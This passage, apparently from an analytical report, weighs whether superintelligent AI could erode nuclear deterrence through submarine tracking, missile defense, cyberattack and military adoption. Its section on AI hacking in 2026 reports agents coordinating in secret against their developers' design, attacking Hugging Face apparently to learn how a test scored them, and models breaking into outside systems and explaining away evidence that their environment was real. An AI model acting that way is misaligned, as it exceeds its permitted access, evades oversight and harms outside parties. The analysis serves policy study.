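For 100 mobile launchers, each caught with probability 0.99, it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

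The chance of catching every submarine and every launcher is then only about 22 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching all 10 submarines, the attacker would need a 99.5 percent chance of catching each one. To have the same chance of catching all 100 launchers, it would need a 99.95 percent chance of catching each one.

A single surviving submarine could do enormous damage. A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, for a maximum of 96. The United States has 44 interceptors that can stop intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 percent, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent.

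Analysts disagree about how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. On this view, a 60 percent chance of complete success is far too low for an attacker. Pimpale thinks some governments, especially authoritarian ones or those already at war, might accept the loss of a city or two.

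These odds depend heavily on the assumption that detection failures are independent. Suppose instead that the attacker's tracking network either works perfectly, with probability 0.95, or fails completely because the rival has learned to fool it. The chance of catching any given submarine is still 0.95, but the attacker now catches all 10 in 95 percent of cases and none in the other 5 percent. Correlated failure makes complete success more likely but failure much worse, because the attacker would face 10 submarines instead of one or two. Real failures would probably be a mixture of independent and correlated ones. The attacker would also struggle to estimate the chance of complete failure, since it couldn't rehearse against the rival's actual fleet without revealing its plans.

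### Finding and following submarines

The United States could once do much of what the scenarios describe. According to Lieber and Press, it trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during periods of the Cold War. American attack submarines detected the Soviet boats as they left port and followed them with passive sonar, which listens for noise without emitting any. This worked because the Soviet submarines were much louder than the American ones.

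Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. An American general has described one modern Russian submarine as nearly as quiet as American ones. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and would need them for many other jobs in a war.

A navy that cannot start at the port has to search. If *T* is the time it would take to sweep the whole area once, the chance of having found a randomly moving submarine after time *t* is

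1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

A single full sweep has only a 63 percent chance of finding the submarine, because it may move into water the searcher has already covered. Reaching 95 percent takes about three times as long, and 99 percent more than four times as long. These figures assume a perfect sensor, no false alarms and a submarine that does not try to evade.

After finding a submarine, the attacker has to keep following it. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the follower has to maneuver to work out the range, and it must stay quiet while moving at least as fast as the submarine. Stefanick doubts that undersea drones will do this reliably within the next decade or two. He cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power source, which could travel 2,780 kilometers at about 9 kilometers an hour before running out of energy after 12 or 13 days. Following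 a submarine through a 10-week patrol would therefore take six such drones in turn. Diesel engines would give more range but make too much noise. Small nuclear reactors might work, but Stefanick expects a sufficiently quiet reactor-powered drone to cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

The handovers determine how many drones the attacker needs. Nobody knows in advance where the submarine will go, so a replacement has to be within signaling distance wherever the previous drone runs low. Stefanick assumes a signaling range of 10 kilometers, which is already generous for a drone trying to stay hidden. One drone for every 10-by-10-kilometer square in 10 million square kilometers of ocean comes to

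10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 100,000 drones

with many more in transit or under repair. That is roughly 30 times the "perhaps a few thousand" in *AI 2027*.

The scenario's number is more plausible for a smaller sea. American missile submarines spread out across the Atlantic and Pacific, but China and Russia keep theirs in "bastions", waters near home that their own forces protect. The Yellow Sea, one of the areas China is thought to use, covers about 400,000 square kilometers, so the same grid would need about 4,000 drones. But China could also find the drones most easily in these waters, using seabed sensors, aircraft and its own drones, which can recharge near shore.

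Stefanick treats this as a contest between two random searches. The chance that the defender finds the intruder first is the defender's detection rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates. If Chinese sensors take five days on average to find an intruder, and the intruder takes 20 days on average to find a submarine, the Chinese find the intruder first 80 percent of the time. A submarine crew that suspects it is being followed can also lead the follower past friendly sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

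Satellites could search for submarines without entering defended waters. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from echoes collected along a satellite's path, can sometimes detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Lidar, which times reflected laser light, can find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters, but clouds and sea ice block it. Pimpale proposes combining both kinds of satellite with undersea drones that follow each submarine once a satellite has spotted it. Stefanick found no available evidence that radar can reliably track submarines that stay deep and slow, although it might work against faster submarines in shallow water.

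Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*), also considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades. He examines quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. Lieber and Press are more pessimistic about concealment in general, but Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for applying their argument to American submarines.

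Some sources disagree. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looks ahead to the 2050s, warns in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that the oceans could become transparent to sensors as early as the 2030s.

Superintelligence could change the timing of Stefanick's forecast more easily than its conclusion. The forecast covers 20 years, presumably at the normal pace of research. At ten times that pace, 20 years of research would take two. But he expects new technology to help the defender more than the attacker, and faster research would not reverse that unless only the attacker had it. He also points out that tracking software can lose a target even with unlimited computing power if its sensors produce too many false alarms. A superintelligence would therefore have to build better sensors and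 put them in the water, as well as write better software.

New physics might help detect submarines. Pimpale mentions neutrinos, particles that no shielding can stop, and estimates that a submarine's reactor emits 10¹⁸ of them a second. At a distance of 100 kilometers, that is only about 800 per square centimeter each second, thousands of times fewer than the Earth's natural radioactivity produces. He hopes for much smaller neutrino detectors, but calls this speculative.

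### Mobile launchers and parked bombers

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines. Russia and China, but not the United States, have mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, and in peacetime they keep them at known bases. In a crisis the launchers would drive out onto roads, often in mountains. Pimpale estimates that radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, which gives a launcher time to hide or drive perhaps 20 kilometers. Enough satellites would close that gap. The United States plans a constellation that tracks moving vehicles, with the first launch in 2028. Pimpale thinks the United States could build continuous coverage without any AI advantage.

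But mobile missile launchers are cheap to hide. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and a layer of opaque fabric blocks ordinary cameras. Pimpale estimates that a defender could build these covered roads and deploy decoy launchers within months. If the defender had nine convincing decoys for each of 100 real launchers, the attacker would have to hit 1,000 targets. The United States has roughly 1,700 deployed strategic warheads and would need many of them to attack silos.

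The attacker could then use lasers that detect engine exhaust drifting out of the tunnels. The defender would have to seal and ventilate the tunnels or run the launchers on electricity. Pimpale notes that the result would resemble the expensive shelter networks the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. Many launchers would survive, but they would no longer be a cheap way to protect missiles.

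The smuggled drones in *AI 2027* are the closest of these ideas to proven technology. In June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine hid more than 100 small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and attacked strategic bombers parked in the open. Ukraine prepared the operation in about a year and a half, without superhuman AI. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine attacked even though Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response.

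Drones like these could hit bombers, submarines in port and launchers outside their shelters. They can't break open a silo or reach a submarine at sea. A superintelligence could probably organize a much larger attack in less than a year, but the missiles in silos and the submarines at sea, which matter most for retaliation, would survive.

### Missile defense

Missile defense is the most important part of Pimpale's argument, because an attacker that could shoot down the last few dozen missiles wouldn't need to find every submarine. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands of cheap ones on the ground. The orbiting interceptors would hit missiles in their first few minutes of flight, before they release their warheads and decoys.

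The official plans are much smaller. When President Trump announced details of the Golden Dome missile defense system in May 2025, he put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be working by the end of his term in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the same month that the orbiting interceptors alone would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years for a system able to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea.

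The cost is so high because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. A study group of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 per missile. By that ratio, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one region. This might be enough to stop the missiles left after a first strike, including the 16 on a surviving Borei submarine, but not a full launch from hundreds of silos.

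Building the system would take years even if designing it took no time. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so keeping 100,000 in place means replacing 20,000 a year. SpaceX, the world's busiest launch company, put roughly 3,000 of its Starlink satellites into orbit in 2025. Its much larger Starship rocket could raise that rate, but launching 100,000 satellites would take more than three years even at ten times the 2025 rate.

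Pimpale's case for cheap interceptors rests partly on the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by 50 to 70 percent. A tenfold reduction would also require production, including materials and physical labor, to become about 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Some of that further reduction is plausible. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which tell a satellite which way it is facing. They can cost over $100,000 although their parts cost a few thousand, and most of the difference pays for research and testing spread over very few units.

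He illustrates the effect with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a given amount of spending by the other. If a missile costs $1 million, defense is more expensive than attack when an interceptor costs $10 million and cheaper when it costs $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall in cost, and a tenfold fall would only make the two equal. Orbiting interceptors also have to be bought 1,600 at a time, so even at $100,000 each, countering one more missile in the same silo field would cost the defender $160 million. Real intercontinental missiles cost tens of millions of dollars or more, which narrows the gap but probably does not close it.

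### What the defender can do, and how quickly

A country that fears a first strike has many possible responses, and most of the fast ones need no advanced technology:

| Response | Main purpose | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drive mobile launchers out of their bases | Escape a strike on known locations | Hours to days |
| Send more submarines to sea, and keep them deep and slow | Make tracking harder | Days to weeks |
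| Adopt launch on warning | Save silo-based missiles | Months, with early-warning sensors already in place |
| Build mesh tunnels and decoy launchers | Defeat satellites | Weeks to months |
| Put stored warheads on existing missiles | Overwhelm missile defense | Months to about two years |
| Add seabed sensors, mines and drones to bastions | Catch anything following a submarine | One to several years |
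| Build new silos | Give the attacker more targets | About three years |
| Build new submarines | Make detection harder | Five to seven years at best |

The times for tunnels, decoys and submarines come from Pimpale. The other times are rough estimates based on past practice, such as China building about 300 silos in about three years.

These measures have drawbacks. Submarines and their crews need time in port, and launch on warning makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. An attacker could also try to work around the measures, and Pimpale expects the side with better AI to adapt faster than the defender.

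AI would also help the defender, if the defender had it. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that AI will improve camouflage and deception as much as detection, for example with undersea drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine. A lead in either deception or detection might be brief and hard to judge at the time. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, RAND Corporation researcher Edward Geist similarly argues that AI could make deception easier than detection, and that nobody knows whether such a world would be stable.

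The defender has the easier task because it needs only one submarine to escape, while the attacker must know where all of them are. Decoys are especially damaging because they keep the attacker from choosing when to strike. An attacker that knew when it was following all 10 submarines could wait for that moment to strike. But Stefanick explains that false tracks look exactly like real ones, so an attacker that believed it was following 10 submarines might be following seven submarines and three decoys.

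Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani published "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it with 80,000 Hours the following year. They agree that a state able to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would have unmatched power to coerce. Their interviewer, Rodriguez, summarizes their view as "AI probably won't give any state that ability."

### The case for fast erosion

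The best argument that deterrence could fail soon rests on a surprise attack in peacetime, which would not require the ability to track submarines throughout the ocean. Pimpale's longer analysis describes an attack while mobile launchers are at their bases, bombers are on the ground and only a few submarines are at sea. With two submarines at sea instead of 10, a 95 percent chance of catching each gives about a 90 percent chance of catching both.

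The attacker would first have to stop its rival from launching on warning. Submarines near the rival's coast could fire missiles on low, fast trajectories that reach any inland target within 10 minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders need more than 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch. Jamming, and perhaps cyberattacks on warning systems, would confuse the rival's leaders further.

Surviving submarines might not receive orders for some time. The aircraft that would replace destroyed American transmitters broadcast at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts for land-based systems, so an attacker with land-based transmitters could jam their signals. Interceptors would shoot down any missiles that were still launched.

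Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could build the surveillance network in two to four years and be ready to strike in two to five. A rival would need five to seven years to build better submarines, so it could be exposed for a time. He also suggests that the attacker could hide its preparations, for example by adding radar functions to communications satellites such as Starlink.

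This plan depends heavily on secrecy. Pimpale calls coordinating such a strike the biggest uncertainty, because it would take months of preparation across several branches of the armed forces, and any leak would lead the rival to disperse its launchers and send its submarines to sea. Jamming only delays retaliation. British submarines, for instance, carry sealed letters telling their commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

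A superintelligence might shorten the design work in this timetable to weeks, but not the launches, sea trials and production. The following are rough judgments of how far each mechanism could get after superintelligence arrives, assuming that the rival notices at least part of the buildup and has its own, less advanced AI.

| Mechanism | Within one year | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
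| Small drones against parked bombers and submarines in port | Likely | Likely | Likely, unless the rival has built shelters |
| Finding mobile launchers in the open | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Finding launchers among tunnels and decoys | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| Following every submarine in a bastion | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Following every submarine in the open ocean | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible with new kinds of sensors |
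| Stopping a few dozen surviving missiles | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Plausible |

Aschenbrenner's one to three years would therefore be long enough for attacks on exposed weapons but probably not for a disarming strike on a prepared nuclear power. Such a strike looks possible within ten years if the leader keeps a lead of several years throughout. With a lead of a few months, as in *AI 2027*, the rival could copy many of the leader's sensors and use them to protect its own submarines.

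### Fear of a first strike

Governments will react before they have proof that their weapons have become vulnerable. Pimpale expects a country that fears losing its deterrent to build more weapons, shorten the time it allows for a launch decision, rely more on launch on warning and perhaps target its rival's AI industry. He reports that fear of an American first strike was allegedly one reason China moved toward launch on warning. China also objected strongly when the United States placed a missile defense battery in South Korea to protect against North Korean missiles, because the battery's radar might have helped distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys.

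*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats beliefs about technological progress as a separate influence on the risks countries take when they bring AI into nuclear forces. Countries may overestimate or underestimate that progress. The Modern War Institute article suggests that uncertainty could encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying, but could also discourage a first strike, since an attacker that doubts its own information has more reason to hold back.

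The effects could therefore come years before any of the weapons. If China cut its decision time to a few minutes in 2029 because it expected American interceptors in 2035, the risk of accidental nuclear war would rise six years before the interceptors existed.

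## Cyberattack as a way to disarm a rival

Even a country with superintelligence would need years to track submarines and build interceptors, but hacking needs no factories or sea trials. The earliest dates for military dominance therefore depend heavily on whether a cyberattack could disarm a rival.

Scenario writers differ widely in how much they claim for AI cyberattacks. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues only that hacking will be one of the first AI skills to matter geopolitically. His reasons are that AIs are improving especially fast at coding, hacking requires no laboratory or bomb-making chemicals, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. In *AI 2027*, defense officials worry that a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down a rival's military altogether.

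That last claim is very demanding when the rival is a nuclear power. The attack would have to simultaneously stop nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons from launching, and keep them from launching until the attacker had destroyed them or the rival had given in. The attacker would also need to be confident beforehand that it would work.

### Hacking in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the first American cyberattacks on China's isolated data center fail, and the two countries are in a deadlock by December 2027. The threat of American hacking still limits China's national AI effort, which by August of that year has almost all the country's AI computing power but leaves out the chips at poorly secured sites.

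Hacking also slows DeepCent's research. If the 25 percent slowdown of December 2027 held for two months and the 40 percent slowdown of February 2028 held until the deal in July, DeepCent would lose

0.25 × 2 + 0.40 × 5 = 2.5 months

of progress. That is a lot in a race where the leader is only a few months ahead, and it may be the most realistic military use of AI hacking in the scenario. But it only delays research.

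### What state hackers have done

Governments have carried out serious cyberattacks for about two decades. These are five of the best-documented operations:

| Operation | Known preparation | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, against Iran, about 2009–10 | At least three years | Broke about 1,000 of some 9,000 uranium centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | At least six months | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours |
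| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Not public | Tens of thousands of modems stopped working | Days for the network, weeks to replace modems |
| Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, December 2023 | At least seven months | About 24 million customers lost service | About a week |
| Volt Typhoon, against US infrastructure | At least five years in some networks | No known disruption | None so far |

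Stuxnet matters most here because its target, Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, had no internet connection. The attackers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, still got their software inside. According to the New York Times, they had first tested it on centrifuges of the same type. American officials estimated that the attack set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London disputed this in 2013, finding that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period of the attacks. Either way, several years of work by two of the world's most capable intelligence services broke about a tenth of the centrifuges at one site. A nuclear arsenal has many kinds of launcher, radio and computer, and each kind would need its own attack.

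The Viasat attack is one example of what hacking can add to an invasion. It hit a satellite internet service used by Ukraine's armed forces about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, and Western governments blamed Russia. A Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the military relied mainly on other links and used the satellite service as a backup. The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, presumably unintentionally.

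Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. American agencies warned in February 2024 that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies, and they believed it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) points out that state hackers had the advantage long before they had AI. Nobody has seen what would happen if China used this access. Power cuts and stalled ports could delay American forces on their way to the Pacific but would not stop a submarine from firing its missiles.

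An American campaign against North Korean missiles may be the closest thing to an attempt at cyber disarmament. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile program in 2014, and that one type of missile had then failed in 88 percent of its launches. Outside analysts could not tell how many failures were due to sabotage rather than bad engineering. North Korea switched to a different engine and tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017. If the sabotage worked, it delayed a small and inexperienced missile program by about three years.

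### Hacking as a substitute for force

Most scholars of cyber conflict doubt that hacking can replace military force. Thomas Rid argued in his 2012 article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" that every known cyberattack was sabotage, espionage or subversion. Erik Gartzke argued in "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013) that an attacker gains little from a temporary outage unless it has forces ready to exploit it, so hacking mostly helps countries that are already strong. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared more than 1,800 cyberattacks with the fighting in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 and found no measurable effect on the battlefield.

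In a 2021 explanation, Lennart Maschmeyer argued that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. If they work quickly, they usually do less damage or lose control of the effects. Attacks that are both intense and well controlled take a long time to prepare.

These conclusions come from operations that people planned and ran. Much of the preparation time in the table was skilled labor, which AI could make cheap, so AI seems most likely to ease the speed constraint in Maschmeyer's trade-off.

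"Thermonuclear Cyberwar" (2017), by Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, makes a different argument that doesn't depend on labor costs. A country can show a rival its missiles and still use them, but if it revealed secret access to the rival's command network, the rival would look for the intruder and shut it out. If the attacker keeps quiet, the rival still believes its weapons work and has no reason to back down in a crisis. Secret access could therefore help with a surprise attack but is of little use for coercion, which is how many of the scenarios expect a leader to win without a war.

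### AI hacking in 2026

In a 2025 forecast, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely through 2027 and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. Progress has been faster than the NCSC forecast. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025), and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

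Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models were solving the institute's hardest network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network has stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

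The test had no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, but a government using its own model would do the same. The sample was small, too. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs (0.78¹²), as GPT-6.2 Astra did. Even a 78 percent success rate should worry a company, but a disarming attack would need a far higher one.

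AI agents have also broken into real systems, mostly by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began roughly three days after the first message. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

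The agents organized themselves without human direction. One agent handed out about 10 percent of all the assignments while it was active, and the group reached goals that no agent could have reached alone. They went from first contact to a joint operation in three days, much faster than the state hackers who spent months inside Ukraine's networks before they attacked. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so some details may be wrong.

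Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during similar tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run involved a single copy of the model and lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

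One of the models attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Others explained away strong evidence that their environment was real. Claude Mythos 5 performed worst, taking a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of simulated repeats of the problem, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Maschmeyer's problem of control therefore remains when AI carries out the attack. A government attacking a nuclear power would need to be sure that its AI was attacking the right network and would stop when told to.

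Criminals and states now deliberately use AI agents in cyberattacks. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agents worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost than human attackers. But they exploited known weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

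### From company networks to nuclear command

Nearly all of this evidence comes from commercial systems connected to the internet. Nuclear command networks differ from them in several ways that matter to an attacker.

An attacker would first have to reach the network, which is difficult because governments keep their most important nuclear systems off the internet. That takes an insider, a compromised supplier or some physical route, and smarter software doesn't make recruiting a spy much faster. The equipment is also often old and unusual. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command system until 2019. An AI that has learned from millions of public programs knows much less about hardware that only one country's missile forces use. It also can't easily practice on a copy, as Stuxnet's makers did with centrifuges of the right type, because nobody has a duplicate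 of a system like China's command network.

Nuclear forces also have backups. In October 2010 a hardware fault at a base in Wyoming cut the launch centers' contact with 50 American nuclear missiles, a ninth of the land-based force, for about 45 minutes. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft. A launch order is a short coded message, so governments can send it by landline, radio, satellite or plane. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders even if an attack had killed its leaders, and Russia is thought to keep it running. Against such a rival, cutting the links to the leadership might cause the launch the attacker was trying to prevent.

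Some evidence suggests that weapons are easier to hack than their owners think. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. The testers had the Pentagon's permission and often started with some access. The report is still good evidence that poor security can go unnoticed in an isolated network, and a superintelligence that got inside one might find a great deal to exploit.

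A much smaller cyberattack could matter more. In the surprise attack Pimpale describes, hackers would only need to confuse the rival's warning system for about 15 minutes, which is closer to what hackers have already done. But the attacker would still have to build everything else the strike requires.

A defender can't easily tell whether an intruder in its command network is spying or preparing such an attack. The 2018 US nuclear strategy listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the circumstances in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons. An intrusion that failed, or was only meant to gather information, could therefore be dangerous for both sides.

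### Finding and fixing flaws with the same AI

Many companies and governments already use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. In early November, British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since attackers may be using AI for work they used to do by hand.

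Fixing a flaw is often harder than finding it. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC explains why defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attack either works or doesn't, which gives an AI a clear signal to learn from that defense lacks. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the outage they were trying to prevent, so a person has to approve each important change. The problem is probably worse in armed forces, which have to test changes to a weapon thoroughly and may have to wait for a ship to return to port to install them.

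An invented example shows how much depends on the relative speed of the two sides. Suppose that disarming a rival requires access to five separate systems at the same time. The attacker keeps its access to each for 24 months on average before the defender finds it, and then takes six months to get back in. At any moment, the chance that it has access to a given system is

24 ÷ (24 + 6) = 0.80

and, if the systems are independent, its chance of having access to all five is 0.80⁵, or about 33 percent.

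| Who becomes six times faster | Average time with access | Time to get back in | Chance of access to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 months | 6 months | 33% |
| Attacker only | 24 months | 1 month | 82% |
| Defender only | 4 months | 6 months | 1% |
| Both | 4 months | 1 month | 33% |

If both sides speed up equally, the attacker gains nothing. A lead in AI would matter only while the rival's defenders couldn't match it. Even the 82 percent in the attacker's best case is far too low for a first strike, and access doesn't guarantee that the attack will work.

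Unlike a bank or a hospital, a nuclear force can also defend itself by disconnecting equipment and going back to older radios and paper codes, if it accepts some inconvenience. These steps take days or weeks and need no AI. They make it easier for nuclear forces to stay ahead of attackers than for the civilian economy, which can't function offline.

### How early each effect could come

Alexander's claim has held up well. Governments were already treating AI hacking as a security problem in 2026, before anyone had built a superintelligence. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. In NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to RUSI's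 *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he counted more than 200 incidents affecting such infrastructure in the year to May 2026, about three-quarters of them probably linked to states.

Within months after superintelligence arrives, the leading country could plausibly steal most of the data a rival kept on connected networks, disrupt the rival's phones, power and ports for days at a time, and slow its AI research by roughly the percentages in *AI 2027*. These effects could matter a great deal in a conventional war, particularly over Taiwan, where delaying forces by a few days could affect the outcome.

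Disarming a prepared nuclear power by hacking alone looks very unlikely within the first year and still unlikely within three. The attacker would need a way into isolated networks, detailed knowledge of unfamiliar equipment and a rival that didn't notice in time. An AI lead of several years would make all of these easier, since the rival's defenders would have much weaker tools. With a lead of six months, the officials' fear that an opponent could end up "blind" is reasonable for some of its sensors and for a short period, but "defenseless" goes much further than any known operation supports.

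## How quickly armed forces have adopted AI

Hacking tools go to small specialist units that can start using them within days. Most other military uses of AI require thousands of people to change how they work, and some require commanders to give up decisions they now make themselves. In the scenarios, these changes take a few months. The Pentagon has been putting modern AI into service since 2017, and Ukraine has done so during a war, so their experience can be compared with that estimate.

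### The handover in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, procurement rules are still slowing the Pentagon down in late 2026. In August 2027, the President asks whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks. By December, senior officers can directly consult groups of Agent-5 copies running on extra-secure computers. In 2028, 5 to 16 months after the President's question, American commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans "out of the loop" (letting machines act without a person's approval) and speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces and the defense industry.

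Armed forces adopt AI at least as quickly in the slowdown ending. The Pentagon gets first claim on the new robots in May 2028, a month after superintelligence arrives, and China has integrated its own AI into its armed forces by June.

Fear of China drives most of the story. Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons persuade American commanders, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By then, almost everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours every day. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the plot would hold even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. They add in a footnote that Agent-5 is the best American strategist "in every wargame and simulation".

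Success in simulations has not led to quick adoption so far. In August 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An AI first flew a modified F-16 in December 2022 and first flew one against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, with safety pilots on board. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. Moving from a simulated victory to a real practice fight therefore took three years, and practice fights are still far short of use in a squadron.

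### Maven and the Pentagon's AI assistants

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts couldn't keep up with the video coming from drones. Maven's software picked out vehicles and people in the footage, and American forces in the Middle East were using it within eight months. Google, one of the contractors, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested.

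Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map, suggests targets and helps staff pass them to the units that will attack. In February 2024 it helped find targets for more than 85 American strikes in Iraq and Syria. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract that May extended the system to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands.

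Growth then sped up. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The war with Iran came in between, and another official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that the Marine Corps expanded its licenses from October 1. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

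These officials are promoting a system they run, and the count of targets doesn't show how many Maven found or how many were correct. A hundred thousand users is only about 3 percent of the roughly three million people who work for the Pentagon. Still, the project took eight months to reach its first users, almost nine years to reach 50,000 and about eight more months to double that.

General AI assistants reached the armed forces later but spread faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the Pentagon took until December 2025 to open GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Staff needed only a browser, and by the Pentagon's count more than a million people had used the site within about two months. A superintelligence could probably reach officers through the same website in days or weeks as an adviser, because drafting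 a report for a general is much easier to approve than controlling a missile battery.

### Ukraine's wartime shortcuts

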